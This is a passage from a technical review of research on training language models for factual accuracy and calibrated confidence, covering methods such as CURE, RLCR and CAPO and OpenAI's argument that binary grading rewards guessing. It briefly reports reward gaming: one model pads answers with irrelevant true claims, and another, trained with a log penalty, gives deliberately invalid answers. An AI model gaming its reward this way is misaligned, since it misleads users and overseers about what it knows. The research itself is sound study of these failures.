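| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The model with the most correct claims and the highest share of correct claims had the lowest win rate, because it had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. Counting correct and false claims isn't enough to tell whether an answer has improved. The version rewarded for both accuracy and relevance made half as many false claims as the original and 23% more correct ones, and its win rate was above 50%.

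Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO, using pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10% so that the model couldn't simply learn to write less. Its share of correct claims was almost as high, at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. All these results rely on automatic checking. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, though in different implementations.

Reinforcement learning that doesn't target factual accuracy may make long answers worse. On the same benchmarks, 44.7% of the claims from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that reasoning training. R1's answers also contained fewer correct claims. Chen and colleagues suspect that rewards for checkable answers in math and code don't account for factual accuracy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards more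 than accuracy, using a checklist of facts that a good answer should cover.

### Confidence for each claim

A long answer usually mixes things the model knows well with guesses, so a single confidence rating is little help in judging any one claim. Two methods from 2026 train models to rate their confidence in each part and leave out the doubtful ones.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) check each step of the model's reasoning with VeriScore and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step, and they train the model on the labeled reasoning and revised answer with supervised fine-tuning. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of correct claims rose from 62.7% to 72.5%.

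The model's answers also became 61% shorter. Luo and colleagues report almost no loss of coverage, which went from 79.9 to 78.8, but their measure can miss a large loss. It divides the number of correct claims by a typical number for that kind of question and caps the result at 100%. If the typical number is 20, an answer that drops from 40 correct claims to 20 still scores 100%. If the number of claims had shrunk in proportion to length, the model would have lost more than half of its correct claims. The shorter answers may contain more claims per word, but some of the gain almost certainly comes from making fewer claims.

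Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the model list its claims with a confidence from 0 to 1 for each. After SFT and a round of reinforcement learning on the format, their method, CURE, trains confidence and accuracy separately. For confidence, it uses DPO on pairs that contain the same claims with different ratings, preferring the ratings that better match the fact checks. For accuracy, it uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

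$$r = \sum_k (z_k - 0.6)$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it is false. A correct claim adds 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. This stage doesn't update the model on the tokens that express confidence, to avoid undoing the earlier training. When the model answers a user, software drops every claim rated below 0.8.

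The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, a set of prompts that often lead to hallucinations.

| Stage | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After format training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| After confidence training | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| After accuracy training | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |
| Confidence and accuracy trained together (best version) | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |

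Training both at once gave nearly the same accuracy, but the confidence ratings were worse at separating correct claims from false ones. With joint training, about 95% of the ratings were above 0.9. Liu and Wang argue that the model learns little about confidence because the algorithm compares whole answers, which differ more in their claims than in how well the confidence ratings fit those claims.

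Confidence training raised accuracy by more than four points even though both answers in each preference pair made the same claims. Better filtering of doubtful claims could explain much of that gain, in which case the model would again be more accurate because it says less. Liu and Wang plot accuracy against recall for many settings on a benchmark that measures coverage, and CURE beats both the original assistant and Chen and colleagues' model. A stricter cutoff still raises accuracy but removes some correct claims. The comparison with other models is slightly uneven, because CURE is scored on claims it listed itself, while VeriScore extracts the other models' claims from their answers.

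On biographies, CURE raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its confidence ratings were worse than the original assistant's token probabilities. Their ECE was 0.189, compared with 0.124, and their AUROC was slightly lower. Even on FactBench, where their AUROC was 0.667, the ratings only weakly separated true claims from false ones.

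## Rewards for correct answers and for accurate confidence

Preference training may not be the main cause of overconfidence. Developers also train and test models with scores that reward correct answers and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. In one experiment, rewarding a base model only for correct answers pushed its stated confidence to nearly 100%. When the reward also penalized inaccurate confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and accuracy was about one point lower. The benefit was smaller on types of questions the model hadn't trained on.

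### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with only a 10% chance of being right should still guess, because the guess is worth 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies against a rubric, and "I don't know" may score lower than a passable reply that contains hallucinations.

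The paper traces the errors themselves to pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. OpenAI proves that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the text it learned from. Calibration here means only that the model and the training text produce high-probability statements equally often, a weaker condition than a low ECE. The proof still means post-training can reduce errors while damaging this kind of calibration.

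To stop rewarding guesses, OpenAI proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect this score from answering:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) The table shows the expected score at several thresholds.

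| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Liu and Wang reward the claims in a long answer using the same rule at $t = 0.6$, with every score multiplied by 0.4.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini under ordinary grading. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, because o4-mini gives far more wrong answers. The test instructions didn't mention the penalty to either model, which is why OpenAI wants instructions to state the threshold. A model that can adjust to a stated threshold could score best at every threshold.

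The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence. Ordinary grading ignores confidence, so a model could guess on every question and still give an accurate confidence, such as 30%, for each answer. The paper also contains no training experiment, so evidence on whether correctness rewards raise confidence has to come from other work.

### A reward for accurate confidence

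Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward instead of the test. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, considers what could be wrong and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, the wrong answer would lose only 0.01. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward simplifies to

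$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by setting $q = p$, which is calibration. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A model that gave answers it knew were wrong and stated zero confidence in them would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would earn nothing.

Some proper scoring rules don't prevent this trick. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, so a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task of predicting random draws. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while the one trained with the squared penalty kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic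 version didn't collapse into invalid answers, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated.

RLCR is closely related to OpenAI's exam. If the exam scores are multiplied by $1-t$, a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that, for a model that answers whenever its confidence is above $t$, averaging this score over all thresholds and doubling it gives the RLCR reward. For example, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.84 under both calculations.

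In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The test questions included both paragraphs. They also tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense, and repeated the experiment with two more models. Each cell gives the result before training, after RLVR and after RLCR.

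| Starting model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 39.7% / 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 | 53.3% / 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 16.4% / 61.7% / 61.3% | 0.79 / 0.38 / 0.09 | 47.8% / 50.8% / 49.3% | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.53 / 0.65 |
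| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% / 62.7% / 61.8% | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.23 | 62.8% / 65.5% / 65.6% | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.71 |

RLCR had nearly the same accuracy as RLVR and much lower ECE in all three models. It also raised AUROC, which Leng and colleagues' corrected PPO rewards mostly failed to do.

The comparison slightly favors RLCR, because the RLVR models had not been trained to state their confidence. The researchers got a number from them by adding a sentence to the end of the reply. But most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers gave the Qwen2.5 RLVR model the same instructions to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

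Training on 15,000 math problems gave similar results. ECE on math was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, at almost identical accuracy. Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RLCR. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The SFT-initialized model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from how the model filled in the answer field rather than from lost knowledge.

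They also tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentives as OpenAI's rule at $t = 0.5$. ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the other sets, better than RLVR but far worse than RLCR. This reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. For this test they told the model never to abstain, so the results don't show whether it had learned to abstain at the right times.

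Training with a stated threshold seems to teach that skill more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, both threshold-trained models and RLCR models abstained more as the threshold rose, while RLVR models hardly changed. At 4 billion parameters, the threshold-trained model followed the thresholds more closely than the RLCR model but had a lower overall score. At 30 billion parameters, it did better on both.

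### Training on correctness alone

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) had mixed effects on calibration in Damani and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, RLVR lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in two of the three models. On the other question sets, it raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 in Qwen2.5 and by at most 0.01 in the other two models.

As with Leng and colleagues' models, accuracy plus ECE gives a rough estimate of average stated confidence. By this estimate, RLVR raised confidence by 3 to 7 points in every model, both on HotpotQA and elsewhere. Where accuracy rose more than confidence, ECE fell. Part of the accuracy gain on HotpotQA probably came from the model learning to phrase answers as expected, because grading required an exact match.

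Before RLVR, Qwen2.5's stated confidence was about 93%, though it got only 40% of the HotpotQA questions right. It was a base model, so neither RLVR nor preference training had produced that overconfidence. RLVR made the overconfidence worse, to the point that the ratings carried no information about which answers were right. The RLVR model still looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, because it gave 85% to 100% confidence to everything and every method got about 90% of those questions right.

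In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found clearer harm in token probabilities. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math base models with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and measured how often a correct reply had a higher length-corrected probability than a wrong reply to the same problem. This rate fell steadily as accuracy rose during training.

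Their explanation is that GRPO in effect maximizes the average gap in log probability between correct and wrong replies, even if the model then ranks fewer correct replies above wrong ones. Suppose that for each of two problems, the correct reply's log probability is 0.1 higher than the wrong one's. If training raises one gap to 2 and lowers the other to -0.1, the average gap grows from 0.1 to 0.95, but the model now ranks only one of the two pairs correctly.

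Their remedy, CAPO, uses a loss whose effect fades once a pair is in the right order. For a gap of $g$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-g/\tau}\right)$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, the setting used for the larger model, the pair with a deficit of 0.1 gets about 30 times the weight of the pair with a lead of 2. CAPO also excludes correct replies to which the starting model gave a very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses. It excludes wrong replies with a very high probability too, since these may contain one small slip in sound reasoning. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or fell.

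On the 2025 AIME math competition, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked correct replies above wrong ones 79% of the time after CAPO, compared with 54% after GRPO. Accuracy after CAPO was similar to or better than after GRPO across six math tests, so training can raise accuracy without the decline in ranking seen under GRPO. Wang and colleagues tested only math and measured only the ranking, not whether confidence matched accuracy.

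### Three ways to train one Qwen3 model

*Know When You're Wrong* compares SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using examples from the same seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For math and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

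| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The abstract says that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but both slightly lowered calibration error (ECE), and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so there was less room for further damage. The experiment is better evidence that SFT can repair calibration than that GRPO and DPO harm it.

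The trivia results show how a correctness reward distorts confidence. GRPO rewarded the model for correctly judging, yes or no, whether its own answers were right, so the best strategy was to say "yes" whenever an answer had more than a 50% chance of being right. After GRPO, a group of answers that were right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 1%, while the next group, right 67% of the time, had 96%. After SFT, the groups closest to these in accuracy were right 44% and 64% of the time, with average confidence of 46% and 64%.

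This matters when a system uses confidence to decide what to do. The researchers had the model look up a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was almost always close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%. With a cutoff of 0.7, the SFT model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have gotten by looking up all of them.

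The DPO result provides little evidence about human preferences, because the rejected answers were random wrong labels or empty replies. Nobody judged which answer was more helpful, better written or safer, so this training was closer to another reward for correctness than to ordinary preference training.

### Unanswerable questions and the role of preferences

Training on correctness can also affect whether a model answers at all. Questions with no answer are a good test of this, because any definite reply is wrong. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied such questions and call the harm from reinforcement fine-tuning a "hallucination tax." Damani and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, where training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining. If every training problem has an answer and only correct answers earn a reward, the model is never rewarded for saying that a question can't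 be answered.

This makes it harder to attribute overconfidence to preference training in a model that also had RLVR. Developers trained Gemma 3 with both kinds of reward, and Tulu 3's confident errors kept increasing during RLVR. Comparing only the base model and the finished assistant can't separate the effects of the two.

RLVR can't be the whole explanation either, since Zephyr became miscalibrated after DPO without any RLVR. RLVR and preference training may both cause overconfidence because they reward the model for producing the better answer but don't normally reward it for accurately estimating how likely that answer is to be right. Training copies of one base model on RLVR alone, on real preference pairs alone, and on both would give a much better estimate of how much each contributes.

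### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Rewarding accurate confidence works best on questions like those in the training data. Qwen2.5 trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other datasets. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

One reason is that a model may learn to judge how consistently it would answer instead of how likely it is to be right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On two of its test sets, the exam MMLU-Pro and a set of medical questions, most models' confidence followed how consistently they gave the same answer more closely than it followed accuracy. In one example, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

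Consistency is a good substitute for accuracy on subjects where a model is strong, because the answer it repeats is usually right. Consistency fails as a substitute when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and on many such questions the trained confidence was far too high. Repeated sampling misses confident errors about rare facts for the same reason.

Trained confidence ratings can also be too similar. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RLCR's ratings on math problems bunched near the top of the scale and were almost never very low. RLCR had a lower ECE than the paper's own method on the kind of problems used for training, but not on other kinds. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the ratings covered the whole scale, perhaps because two thirds of the training questions lacked information the model needed.

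Rewarding accurate confidence sometimes barely changes the confidence a model states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest, the average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this isn't strong evidence against the method. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence ratings that the model sometimes tries, and a model that nearly always says 92% rarely tries others. SFT from the same starting point reduced ECE to 0.031 on similar questions.

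Two newer methods address this problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of having it write a number, so that training can adjust the confidence directly. It reports the best accuracy and calibration on math and code among the methods compared. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to improve the model's initial confidence ratings. This improved calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, without lowering accuracy, across five reinforcement learning methods and 16 benchmarks that included subjects outside the training data.
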